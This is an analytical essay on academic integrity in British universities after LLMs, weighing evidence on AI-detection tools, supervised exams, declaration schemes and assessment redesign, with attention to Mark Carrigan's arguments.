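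Teachers can still notice possible signs of AI use. A student may leave part of the prompt in her essay, cite references that don't exist, change style abruptly or stray from the assigned reading, although a keen student may also cite work from outside the reading list. Carrigan thinks such signs justify asking her to explain how she wrote the essay, but he doesn't treat them as proof. Alan Greene, who teaches law at Birmingham, calls them "sniff tests" in Times Higher Education's *Have chatbots killed the student essay?* (2025).

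Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, are even more sceptical about style as evidence of AI use. Students' writing changes as they learn, and a teacher who already suspects a student tends to notice whatever fits the suspicion. But Bassett and colleagues think a university can act on invented references without establishing whether the student used AI, because fabricating a source is misconduct either way. This seems right, and it gives teachers a clearer basis for acting than Carrigan does.

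### Essay mills and AI-proof tasks

If teachers can't reliably identify machine-written essays, they might set a different kind of assignment. Carrigan found this solution "slightly too easy". Essay mills, which write students' work for money, had already exposed the weakness of the take-home essay, and online platforms had let them find customers worldwide. Plagiarism software rarely catches a bought essay, because the text is new. LLMs made a similar service almost free.

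Parliament outlawed essay mills in April 2022, but the ban did not solve the problem. *What can essay mills teach us about artificial intelligence?*, a British Educational Research Association post, argues that the law failed and that regulation is the wrong response to new technology. In February 2024 a writer in the London Review of Books called the ban "laughably redundant" now that students had ChatGPT. The post's general claim about regulation goes too far, though, because a university can enforce a rule in its own exam hall even if a government cannot stop sellers abroad.

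Many teachers hope that "authentic" assignments, which resemble tasks outside the university, will keep LLMs out. Carrigan saw some value in these assignments but doubted that they would. A teacher can ask for only so many podcasts or posters in a year, and the models keep improving. He thought that it "probably isn't possible" to design an assessment that no student could in principle complete with an LLM's help, although most students might be unable or unwilling to do so.

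He also thought that staff who rarely use LLMs would misjudge them, and he included himself. When he first tried ChatGPT, he gave it the title of an essay he had recently marked, about a student's experience of Microsoft Teams. He thought the result deserved a low B at most and told a friend it was mediocre. Later he suspected that being able to grade it had reassured him, and he pointed out that much student writing is mediocre too. He worried that many academics had tried an early model, reached the same verdict and never revisited it. But he didn't assume that students knew much more, since most of those on his own master's programme were still using ChatGPT 3.5.

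Kofinas, Tsay and Pike (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments*, tested both markers and authentic tasks at two UK business schools. At each school they took nine pieces of work by past students, three from each undergraduate year. They used ChatGPT 3.5 to produce a second version of each piece with some sections altered, and to write three more pieces from scratch. Two pairs of lecturers at each school then marked that school's 21 samples, knowing that some involved AI. After agreeing on the marks, each pair guessed which samples those were.

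One pair classified 18 of the 21 samples correctly (85.7%) and answered "unsure" for the other three. One of its members led two of the modules. The other three pairs scored between 33.3% and 42.9%, though the scoring was a little harsh because it counted "unsure" as incorrect. One of the pairs on 33.3% classified all seven first-year samples correctly and answered "unsure" for the other 14. The markers at the other school did make wrong guesses, and six times they attributed students' own work to ChatGPT.

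Suspicion may also have affected the marks. Three of the four pairs gave lower marks to student work that had originally earned a first, the top class in British degrees. The pieces that ChatGPT wrote from scratch received between 55 and 70, although each had taken no more than 90 minutes to produce. Markers spotted AI about as easily in authentic assignments as in others. The experiment had only eight markers and used a model that is now obsolete, so we can't use its percentages to judge how well markers do in general. It does support Carrigan's doubts about authentic assignments, and newer models have probably made the markers' job harder.

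### The case for detection

In *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It* (19 October 2026), the philosopher Victor Kumar thinks universities have given up on detection too soon. He cites a study in *Science* that found a 9% rate of AI cheating. The study surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 universities, according to Kapoor, who reported on it for UC Berkeley. But the data came from spring 2024, when AI-written work was often shallow. In Kumar's own introductory course, 68% of students admitted to breaking a course's rules on LLMs, though this figure comes from only one class and counts any breach in any course.

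British figures also suggest that the problem is growing. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* cites a 2026 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI) in which 94% of UK undergraduates used generative AI for assessed work. Much of that use may be legitimate, but the share who put AI-generated text straight into their submissions rose from 3% in 2024 to 12%.

Part of Kumar's argument is that teachers who decline to enforce the rules because they don't want to act as police are being unfair to honest students. Employers may also stop trusting degrees, including those of students who did the work. Carrigan weighs the wrongly accused student against the one who gets away with cheating, but in this post he says little about the rest of the class.

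Kumar wants universities to license Pangram, a commercial detection tool, and switch it on by default in their course software. He mainly wants to deter cheating, and thinks this will work only if students expect checks in every course. A student whose essay is flagged would usually just redo the assignment, and only repeated flags would lead to more serious measures. Kumar shares Carrigan's fear of false accusations and writes that he would rather let a hundred cheats escape than convict one innocent student. He and Carrigan differ mainly over how often the tools are wrong.

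### How accurate the tools are now

In June 2025, Jisc (2025), which advises British universities on technology, still saw no major developments in detection. Independent test results since then have been much more favourable to the best tools than Carrigan's 2024 assessment was.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detection tools on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, along with machine-written counterparts. None of the passages were student essays. Pangram wrongly flagged no more than 1% of the human passages in any genre, and none of the novel extracts or CVs. Two other commercial tools, GPTZero and Originality.ai, stayed below 3%. The free tool RoBERTa wrongly flagged more than half the human passages in most genres.

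The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of three AI detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, that were available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, most of them fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the machine text produced with a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% when Epoch AI made the machine text harder to recognise. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found a similar pattern for Pangram, which wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 27% to 45% of abstracts that an LLM had rewritten, depending on the field.

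There is less evidence from students' own writing. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a teacher used Pangram to check 278 responses that students had written before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged none. Carrigan's description of a tool that wrongly accuses many students therefore does not fit Pangram well in 2026. These tests suggest that Pangram is more likely to miss a cheat than to accuse an honest student.

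Bassett and colleagues would still object that testers use old texts, which they can be sure no LLM wrote, whereas today's students read AI prose all the time and may have begun to write like it. When a tool flags a real essay, there is no known answer to check the result against. This is a good reason to distrust a precise error rate for current students, though it doesn't show that the rate is high. Bassett and colleagues also compare agreement between several detectors to agreement between phrenologists, but that comparison is hard to defend when some tools sort texts of known origin so well.

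The way a university uses a detection tool can also raise the error rate. Pangram and GPTZero have a "mixed" label for text that seems partly human-written and partly machine-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found few false positives among essays labelled "AI", but many more when "mixed" also counted as a flag.

### Second-language writers

Carrigan had good reason to worry about students writing in a second language. In a 2023 experiment described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), seven widely used detectors marked more than half of the English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors then looked for predictable wording, which is common in the prose of people with a smaller vocabulary. Turnitin,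 whose software many universities use, replied that its tool showed a significant gap only in texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

Newer evidence shows that the bias depends on the tool and the language. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. One detector flagged none of them as AI-generated, and another flagged all of them. After a professional editor improved the English, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, while another's fell from 17% to 8%. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the pattern in English.

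Park and colleagues didn't test Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin, the tools a university is more likely to buy. Kumar relies on Pangram's own figures when he says it is reliable for non-native speakers. Carrigan's objection is weaker than it was, but a university with many international students would want an independent test on essays by similar students before accepting Kumar's claim.

### A worked example

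An invented example shows why the false-positive rate matters. Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, an LLM wrote 200 of them, and a detection tool catches 90% of those. The tool correctly flags 180 essays and misses 20. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 8 of the 800 human-written essays. At 0.1%, it wrongly flags about 1.

The share of machine-written essays also matters. The last two rows of the table use Kumar's more cautious assumption that LLMs write 5% of essays.

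| Machine-written essays | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Expected wrong flags | Wrong flags as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 180 | 8 | about 1 in 24 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 180 | 0.8 | about 1 in 226 |
| 50 | 1% | 45 | 9.5 | about 1 in 6 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 45 | 0.95 | about 1 in 48 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, a university that found students guilty on the detector's score alone would punish innocent people every term. Do reports that Vanderbilt University had put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year. Turnitin's early figure of 1% implied up to 750 false flags, so Vanderbilt switched the detector off. The Oxford e-Research Centre cites reports that Australian universities accused about 6,000 students on the basis of detection tools, and that many of the accusations were wrong.

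At 0.1% or below, Kumar's plan looks much more reasonable, because the rare innocent student who is flagged only has to redo an essay. I worry more about his rule on repeated flags. If errors were random, the tool would seldom flag the same innocent student twice. But if something about her style sets it off, it may flag her every time she submits an essay, and the university might then treat the repetition as evidence against her.

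### What a score can't show about mixed work

The example assumes that either a student or a machine wrote each essay. Carrigan rejects this "unhelpful dichotomy". He would instead assume that students' work often combines human and machine contributions, and ask how each student approached the problem, made decisions and used sources, possibly including AI. This leads him towards process-based assessment, which looks at how a student produced a piece of work as well as the result. This kind of assessment also has practical limits.

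Better detection does little to answer this objection. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 published abstracts, about half from 2013–15 and half from 2023–25. Neither of the detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged any of the older originals. They then asked the LLM Gemini to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49% respectively. When Gemini wrote new abstracts from the full articles, Pangram flagged about 97% and GPTZero about 85%.

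Pangram had some grounds for flagging the polished abstracts, since an LLM had reworded them under instructions that allowed more than correcting grammar. But a student who works out her own argument and has Gemini improve the English may get the same flag as one who has Gemini write everything. Both have broken the rules if the course bans all AI, but if it allows help with language, the teacher needs to tell the two students apart and can't do so from the score.

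Turnitin's detector estimates the percentage of an essay that is AI-generated. Lucky Atamhenwan tested it on 81 essays with known amounts of AI text, in a study covered in Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026). It flagged none of the wholly human essays, but it often overstated the AI share in essays with between 15% and 40% AI text, and consistently understated it above 70%. Turnitin replied that its scores rise with the real amount of AI text, and that teachers should use them to start a conversation with students. Even an accurate percentage would measure only the amount of AI text. An LLM that supplied 30% of an essay might have summarised the background or written the part that contains the argument.

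Jabarian and Imas, whose results favour detection more than most, also note that current tools don't show at what stage a writer used an LLM. To find out, a teacher has to look at drafts or talk to the student, much as Carrigan suggested. In one of Kumar's own cases, for example, a student he had confronted sent him a ChatGPT log to show that the first draft was the student's own. Pangram rated that draft as entirely AI, but the log was more damning than the score because it showed that the chat had begun after the confrontation.

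### Supervised exams

Kumar's other answer is to stop relying on unsupervised work. In his lower-level courses, in-class essay exams now make up most of the grade, and take-home essays are practice that he marks only for completion. By contrast, Roberto Serrano of Brown University set a take-home exam in March 2026 and made it harder than usual, Fortune (2026) reported. Of 86 students, 40 scored 100, and the average was 96, up from between 65 and 80 in previous years. Some answers contained unusual passages that matched ChatGPT's.

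Supervised exams are the best reply to Carrigan's claim that teachers can't design LLMs out of assessment. He was writing about ingenious tasks and didn't discuss exams in the post. Having students answer an ordinary essay question in a room without access to an LLM can exclude AI, and it also removes the uncertainty about mixed work. The University of Sydney's two-lane approach supervises some assessments and allows AI in the rest.

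Someone still has to supervise in-class tests. One of Kumar's students, sitting at the back of a lecture hall during a test, saw many of the others consult ChatGPT on their phones. Kumar would like students to type their exams on laptops with software that blocks the internet. But Brown University warns that such software can fail on older machines and conflict with accessibility tools, and that monitoring can make students more anxious.

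Greene also recommends a return to in-person exams, though without enthusiasm. He expects that universities will struggle to find enough large rooms and that courses that switch to exams first will lose applicants. Exams often reward rote learning, and strict time limits leave students less room for critical thinking. As an undergraduate he took almost nothing but exams and hated them. He discovered in a rare module with coursework that he enjoyed research and might make a career of it.

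## Student declarations and changes to assessment

Universities can keep AI out of exams, but they still set a lot of coursework, and many now tell students how they may use LLMs in it. Some label assignments with traffic lights: red for no AI, amber for certain uses and green where they encourage it. Many also ask students to declare how they used AI. In *Talk is cheap* (2025), Corbin, Dawson and Liu argued that none of this makes assessment more trustworthy. Carrigan replied on 27 May 2026, agreeing with about half of their argument.

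Corbin and colleagues distinguish discursive changes from structural ones. A discursive change alters what a university tells students about AI but not the task, so it works only if students know the rule, understand it and choose to follow it. A structural change alters the task itself and works whether or not students follow instructions.

Suppose a lecturer worries that students will have an LLM write their 2,000-word essays. Labelling the essay amber and attaching a declaration form is a discursive change. If she keeps the essay but also questions each student about the argument, the change is structural, because a student who doesn't understand his own essay will do badly whatever he wrote on the form.

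Their first objection to discursive changes is that students may not understand the rules. A large university has to word its categories generally enough to cover every discipline, so students have to guess how a category applies to a particular paragraph. Students also have strong incentives not to comply, and the university has no dependable way of finding out if they don't. Corbin and colleagues conclude that the hours universities spend on traffic lights and declarations would be better spent redesigning assessments.

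### Carrigan's defence of clear rules

Carrigan thought the distinction "genuinely useful" but the thesis "slightly overstated". He assumed that most students start out wanting to learn and to follow the rules, which he noted are different things. Telling them clearly what the university expects helps them do both. He admitted that universities had been bad at this but didn't accept that as a reason to stop trying.

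He also thought Corbin and colleagues had missed some of the schemes' effects. A traffic light or a declaration form gives teachers and students an occasion to talk about AI, and shared norms can develop from those conversations. A university that has made its expectations clear can also design more targeted and fine-grained misconduct procedures.

His reply about students who want to follow the rules persuasively answers the objection about understanding, but it doesn't answer the other two objections for students who would rather not comply. The argument about misconduct is weaker, because a fine-grained procedure needs equally detailed evidence. A university that allows copy-editing but forbids drafting has to find out which of the two a student did, and detection tools can't reliably show this. Clear rules do help when the evidence turns up some other way, since a student who has left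 her prompt in the essay can no longer claim that nobody told her the rules.

Carrigan's hopes for conversation and for better misconduct procedures are also in some tension. A student will probably talk less freely about how she uses Claude if what she says could end up in a misconduct file.

### Manchester's four categories

Manchester adopted its own discursive scheme in April 2026, when its Senate passed a policy on AI in teaching and learning. A group of academics, professional services staff and student representatives had developed the policy, and Carrigan (2026) defended it to colleagues on 19 June in *Building a working consensus on AI in teaching and learning*. He appears to have belonged to the group, since he writes of "the conclusion we reached", but he doesn't describe his own part in it.

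Under the policy, the person in charge of each course unit puts every assignment into one of four categories: AI is prohibited, allowed minimally (for copy-editing, say), allowed for specific purposes that the lecturer sets out in guidance, or required. Carrigan expected most assignments to fall into the middle two.

Traffic-light schemes have only one middle category, amber. According to Carrigan, lecturers tend to choose it because it seems safe, and students still don't learn which uses are acceptable. Splitting amber into minimal and permitted use makes the lecturer decide between them. He conceded that the boundary between the two could be ambiguous, but he welcomed the question of where it lies because teaching teams would have to discuss it. The discussion helps the staff who take part more than it helps a student with a deadline, who still needs to know whether she may ask Claude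 to shorten a paragraph.

Carrigan described AI in assessment as a "wicked problem", a term for problems that have no final answer, and wrote that there are "only better or worse options, involving trade offs". Technology would keep changing, so the university would review the policy every year. Winstone, Gravett and Elkington (2026), in *Black Box Assessment*, report that other researchers also call the problem wicked, but conclude from this that it needs structural responses, not purely discursive ones.

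Carrigan claimed that the policy creates "the structural conditions" for dialogue, but he was using "structural" more loosely than Corbin and colleagues do. By their definition the scheme is almost entirely discursive, since putting an essay in a category changes what students may do but not the essay itself. If a lecturer prohibits AI in a take-home essay, the university still depends on students to comply, and Manchester's guidelines rule out using a detection tool's output as evidence against those who don't.

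### What happens when students have to declare

The British study *Trained to stop learning*, published in March 2026 by the higher education policy website Wonkhe, combined a survey of 1,055 students at 52 institutions with focus groups of student representatives. It concluded that declarations of AI use may be making things worse. According to the study, they penalise honest students while "catching none of the heavy users", and serve mainly to protect the university from liability.

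Students told Wonkhe about tiered frameworks, declaration forms and guidance that differed between tutors on the same programme. None of it was specific enough for them to know what to do on a given assignment. Some said they had received lower grades after avoiding tools they couldn't confirm were allowed, a disadvantage that less cautious students didn't face. Wonkhe also identified at least six ways of using AI, from replacing a search engine to producing text faster, and found that students routinely move between them within one assignment, which makes a single label or one-line declaration a poor description of what they did.

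A study of this kind cannot establish the claim of "catching none". Wonkhe recruited survey respondents through students' unions that subscribe to its services, and the focus groups consisted of student representatives, who are probably more engaged than most students. Students can report that classmates get away with heavy use, but they seldom know about every misconduct case. The evidence that honest students find the rules confusing and burdensome is stronger, because they are describing their own experience.

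Wonkhe found many students working out careful personal ethics of AI use, often more considered than their university's guidance. This fits Carrigan's assumption that most students want to do the right thing. But they were working this out largely alone. Although nearly every university in the study had a policy, the students had evidently not had the conversations he expects discursive schemes to prompt.

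Dickinson and Marshall (2026) previewed the research with a different emphasis in *An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning*. They presented students as making rational choices in a system that had removed the incentives to learn, rather than as confused about AI. The full study contains examples of both. Clearer guidance would make no difference to one master's student in finance, who averaged 80%, used AI as much as possible in subjects they disliked, and contributed little beyond checking for errors that might lower the mark.

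For the second study, *What UK university AI policies actually do*, a note for the Higher Education Policy Institute, Illingworth (2026) searched on 16 February for the AI policies of 163 British institutions with degree-awarding powers and found 96 that the public could read. He first counted how often the policies used 34 terms associated with detection, such as "misconduct" and "penalty", and 43 associated with education, such as "critical thinking". By this measure, 83 of the 96 policies (86%) were mainly educational and only four were mainly about detection.

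He then read 19 of them closely and came to a different conclusion. He judged five to be educational, eight to be oriented towards detection, four to present compliance in educational language, and two to be balanced. Loughborough's policy, for instance, encourages honesty and good scholarship, but the steps it sets out are to save outputs, write an acknowledgement, describe the use and reference the AI. Illingworth sees these steps as a way of keeping evidence for a possible misconduct case.

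None of the 19 policies stated outright that the university trusts its students. Most offered what Illingworth calls conditional trust, where students may use AI if they declare it, keep records and submit to checks. Liverpool's policy warns that a student who refuses to declare "may be attempting to hide" that the work is someone else's, and a rule like that does little to start an open conversation.

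Illingworth chose the 19 policies for variety, so the proportions don't describe the whole sector, and the judgements about what each policy really does are his own. He also argues that trust produces better behaviour, citing research in which universities with honour codes had lower rates of self-reported cheating, though those universities may differ in other ways, such as size or the kind of student they attract. His most useful finding for Carrigan's argument is that seven of the 19 policies sat mainly within rules on academic misconduct, and six of those seven were oriented towards detection.

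The exception was Durham, whose policy separates misconduct from merely "unwise or unethical" uses of AI and punishes only misconduct. It runs to more than 9,000 words, which few students will read in full, but it gives reasons for its rules. So a discursive scheme can achieve what Carrigan wants, though his third reply, about sharper misconduct procedures, points towards the kind of policy in which such a scheme usually fails to. Illingworth did his search two months before Manchester's Senate passed the new policy, so his study doesn't cover it.

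### Whether students know what they contributed

Both studies assume that an honest student could fill in a declaration accurately. Carrigan began to doubt this in *What are the judgements which students are making as they use AI?* (14 August 2026).

Carrigan discussed a paper by Walton and colleagues, who wanted better evidence than students' general reports about themselves. They used a walk-through method to examine how students worked on an assessment, looking for "judgement events", or moments when a student evaluates the AI or its output, which they sorted into six categories. Carrigan liked the approach because it separates the order of judgements from their quality. A teacher could use it to plan an assignment by asking where students will have to make judgements and which ones the course is meant to teach.

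Walton and colleagues also found that using generative AI can help or hinder learning, depending on the circumstances, and that students' own views of what they learned don't show which has happened. Carrigan had been telling people for about a year that universities should help students recognise what learning feels like. He still believed this, but now thought such recognition "a precarious achievement". At the end of the post, he asked where this leaves declarations and schemes that classify assignments if students can't report reliably on their own work. He called this "a HUGE issue" to return to later.

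The problem may be smaller than he feared, at least for some declaration forms. A form can ask what a student did ("Did you use an LLM to make an outline?") or ask her to judge her work ("Is the analysis your own?"). The finding he quotes is about how students judge their learning and their work with AI, so it casts much more doubt on answers to the second kind of question. A student may misjudge how much she learned from ChatGPT and still know that she asked it for an outline.

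Even so, the experiment that Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite suggests that memory fades. Records made during the work would help, and Manchester already asks for them. But detailed records are also what Illingworth calls an audit trail. Keeping them would be more work for conscientious students, and other students could skip them or make them up.

### Changing the task in large classes

Like Carrigan in 2024, Corbin and colleagues favour process-based assessment. They would also link assessments, so that confidence in a student's ability comes from consistent evidence across several. A student might submit a plan, discuss a draft in a seminar and build on the essay in a presentation. She could pass off an LLM's work as her own in any one of these, but would find it harder to do so in all of them.

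Carrigan agreed that process-based assessment was "clearly the way to go in a perfect environment". But he had run a large taught postgraduate programme and knew how hard it was to do at scale. With a big cohort, teachers have to collect plans and drafts through digital platforms. He thought this undermines the assessment security that the method was supposed to provide, meaning the assurance that students did the work themselves under the permitted conditions. He didn't explain why, but a student who uploads drafts from home can have an LLM write them too. He doubted that the method could work reliably outside places like Oxford and Cambridge, where classes are small and teachers know their students over time.

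The arithmetic supports Carrigan. In a class of 300, a 15-minute conversation with each student takes 75 hours, not counting the time spent marking essays.

Wonkhe's research suggests that questioning only some students might still help. Students who knew they would have to show their understanding in person described using AI to test themselves, generate counter-arguments and check their reasoning. The same students described using it on autopilot when nobody was going to question them. One computing student rated his confidence in explaining an AI-assisted assignment at "a 4 or 5, if I'm being generous". If the prospect of being questioned changes how students use AI, a lecturer might question a random tenth of the class, which would take seven and a half hours instead of 75. This could deter students from handing in work they don't understand, but the lecturer would learn little about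 the other 270.

These are students' descriptions of their own behaviour, and Wonkhe didn't run an experiment in which some students expected questions and others didn't. The survey also gives a reason not to blame everything on LLMs. While 38% of students sometimes submitted work that they couldn't fully explain without returning to their sources, AI use was nowhere near the top of the factors that predicted this. Features of the assessment predicted it better. (Plenty of scholars would need their sources too, so the 38% isn't as alarming as it may look.)

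### Two lanes

Carrigan believed that universities needed structural change but that most couldn't afford the kind Corbin and colleagues recommend. He also feared that trust in degrees might collapse before universities managed to change. In his terms, they have to adapt to AI now while working towards integrating it. In another post, he explained that adapting means dealing with AI because it is already there, whereas a university integrates it deliberately, for a purpose. Universities need some control over how they adapt to AI before they can try to integrate it.

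In the May post, Carrigan matched adapting with discursive change and integrating with structural change. The match isn't exact, because a supervised exam is a structural change meant to keep AI out rather than integrate it.

He thought the University of Sydney's two-lane approach, which Liu and a colleague had described in 2023, might be a way of doing both. Supervised assessments are "secure", and the rest, where the university doesn't control the use of AI, are "open". Presumably the secure lane would protect the value of the degree while staff redesigned everything else, though Carrigan said only that the approach offered a framework for thinking about the problem. Corbin and colleagues caution that a lecturer who relabels an old essay "open" and changes nothing else has not made it a better test of what students can do.

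The University of Bath has a British version, set out in *Learning in the Open Lane* (2026). The closed lane covers conditions that actually prevent students from using AI, such as invigilated exams, vivas (oral exams) and in-person performances. Everything else is open, because *Learning in the Open Lane* describes prohibition elsewhere as "often unenforceable and unethical". Nobody has to use AI in the open lane. The framework avoids a weakness of four-category schemes by prohibiting AI only where the prohibition is enforceable. Bath also ran a two-day workshop where staff redesigned units or assessments they were about to teach.

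The approach depends on the secure lane staying secure, and Carrigan was pessimistic about that too. On 28 May, a day after his reply to Corbin and colleagues, he wrote that the prospects for securing the existing assessment system were "extremely limited" in the medium and long term. He argued that software companies are building AI into everything and that wearable devices blur the boundary between people and their technology. Universities would soon be unable to separate work done with technology from work done without it, he thought, so they urgently needed to start reforming assessment.

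This is hard to dispute for essays written at home. It is less convincing for exams, because invigilators can ban smart glasses as they ban phones, even if they will miss some. Carrigan didn't distinguish between essays and exams in the post, though the difference matters a good deal to whether a two-lane system can last.

England's regulator has since moved towards supervised assessment. On 11 November 2026 the Office for Students published a report with Advance HE, a charity that promotes university teaching and governance. According to *Universities and AI* (telescoper, 2026), a blog post by an academic at Maynooth University in Ireland, the report's message was that AI had made it "close to impossible" to assess unsupervised coursework reliably, and that universities should return to exams, vivas and in-person presentations. The blogger would go further and not count any unsupervised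 coursework towards a student's progress or final degree class.

Rust (2026), in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, attributed the phrase "close to impossible" to a single survey respondent and argued that the regulator's advice doesn't require universities to scrap coursework. The Maynooth proposal would also keep coursework, but only as an open lane that earns no marks. That would make degrees easier to trust, but students who already save their effort for work that counts, as Wonkhe's finance student did, might stop taking care over their essays.

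### Building staff capacity

In his 2026 book, *The AI Crisis in Higher Education*, Carrigan looks for much of the answer in how universities are organised. In a passage that Downes quotes, he urges universities to keep developing their capacity to respond "while the ground shifts beneath our feet". He wants them to connect professional development to the networks that academics already form around disciplines and shared problems. The professional norms he called for in December 2024 could develop in these networks, since a historian is more likely to adopt a norm that other historians have worked out than one from a central office.

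Downes thinks the core danger in the book is dependence on AI suppliers, which he traces to universities' weak capacity to respond to change. He reads the book as a call for learning networks, discussion forums, distributed governance, professional development, learning designers ready to work with LLMs, and the deployment of technology. Most of these help staff make good decisions, and Downes's brief review doesn't mention any particular form of assessment.

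The order of these steps matters to Carrigan. In his post on adapting and integrating, he warned that a university that spreads AI tools among staff who know little about teaching with them can make deliberate integration harder, because someone later has to undo the resulting chaotic habits. The programme notes for Neil Selwyn's interview with him for Education Technology Society on 15 November 2026 also put the immediate challenges first, and then perhaps integration that supports core educational values.

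A small part of this already exists at Manchester. Carrigan and Eva Parr, a student research partner, run AI Commons, a project with a newsletter planned for every two to four weeks over 18 months. Each issue has a case study from the university, recommended reading and questions for staff about their own practice. Carrigan introduced it as a space for dialogue that would not prescribe solutions.

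A newsletter is cheap and may well help colleagues agree on what counts as minimal use of AI. The rest of the programme costs more because it requires salaries for learning designers and hours for lecturers to question their students in person. In May, Carrigan expected the financial crisis in British universities to keep getting worse.
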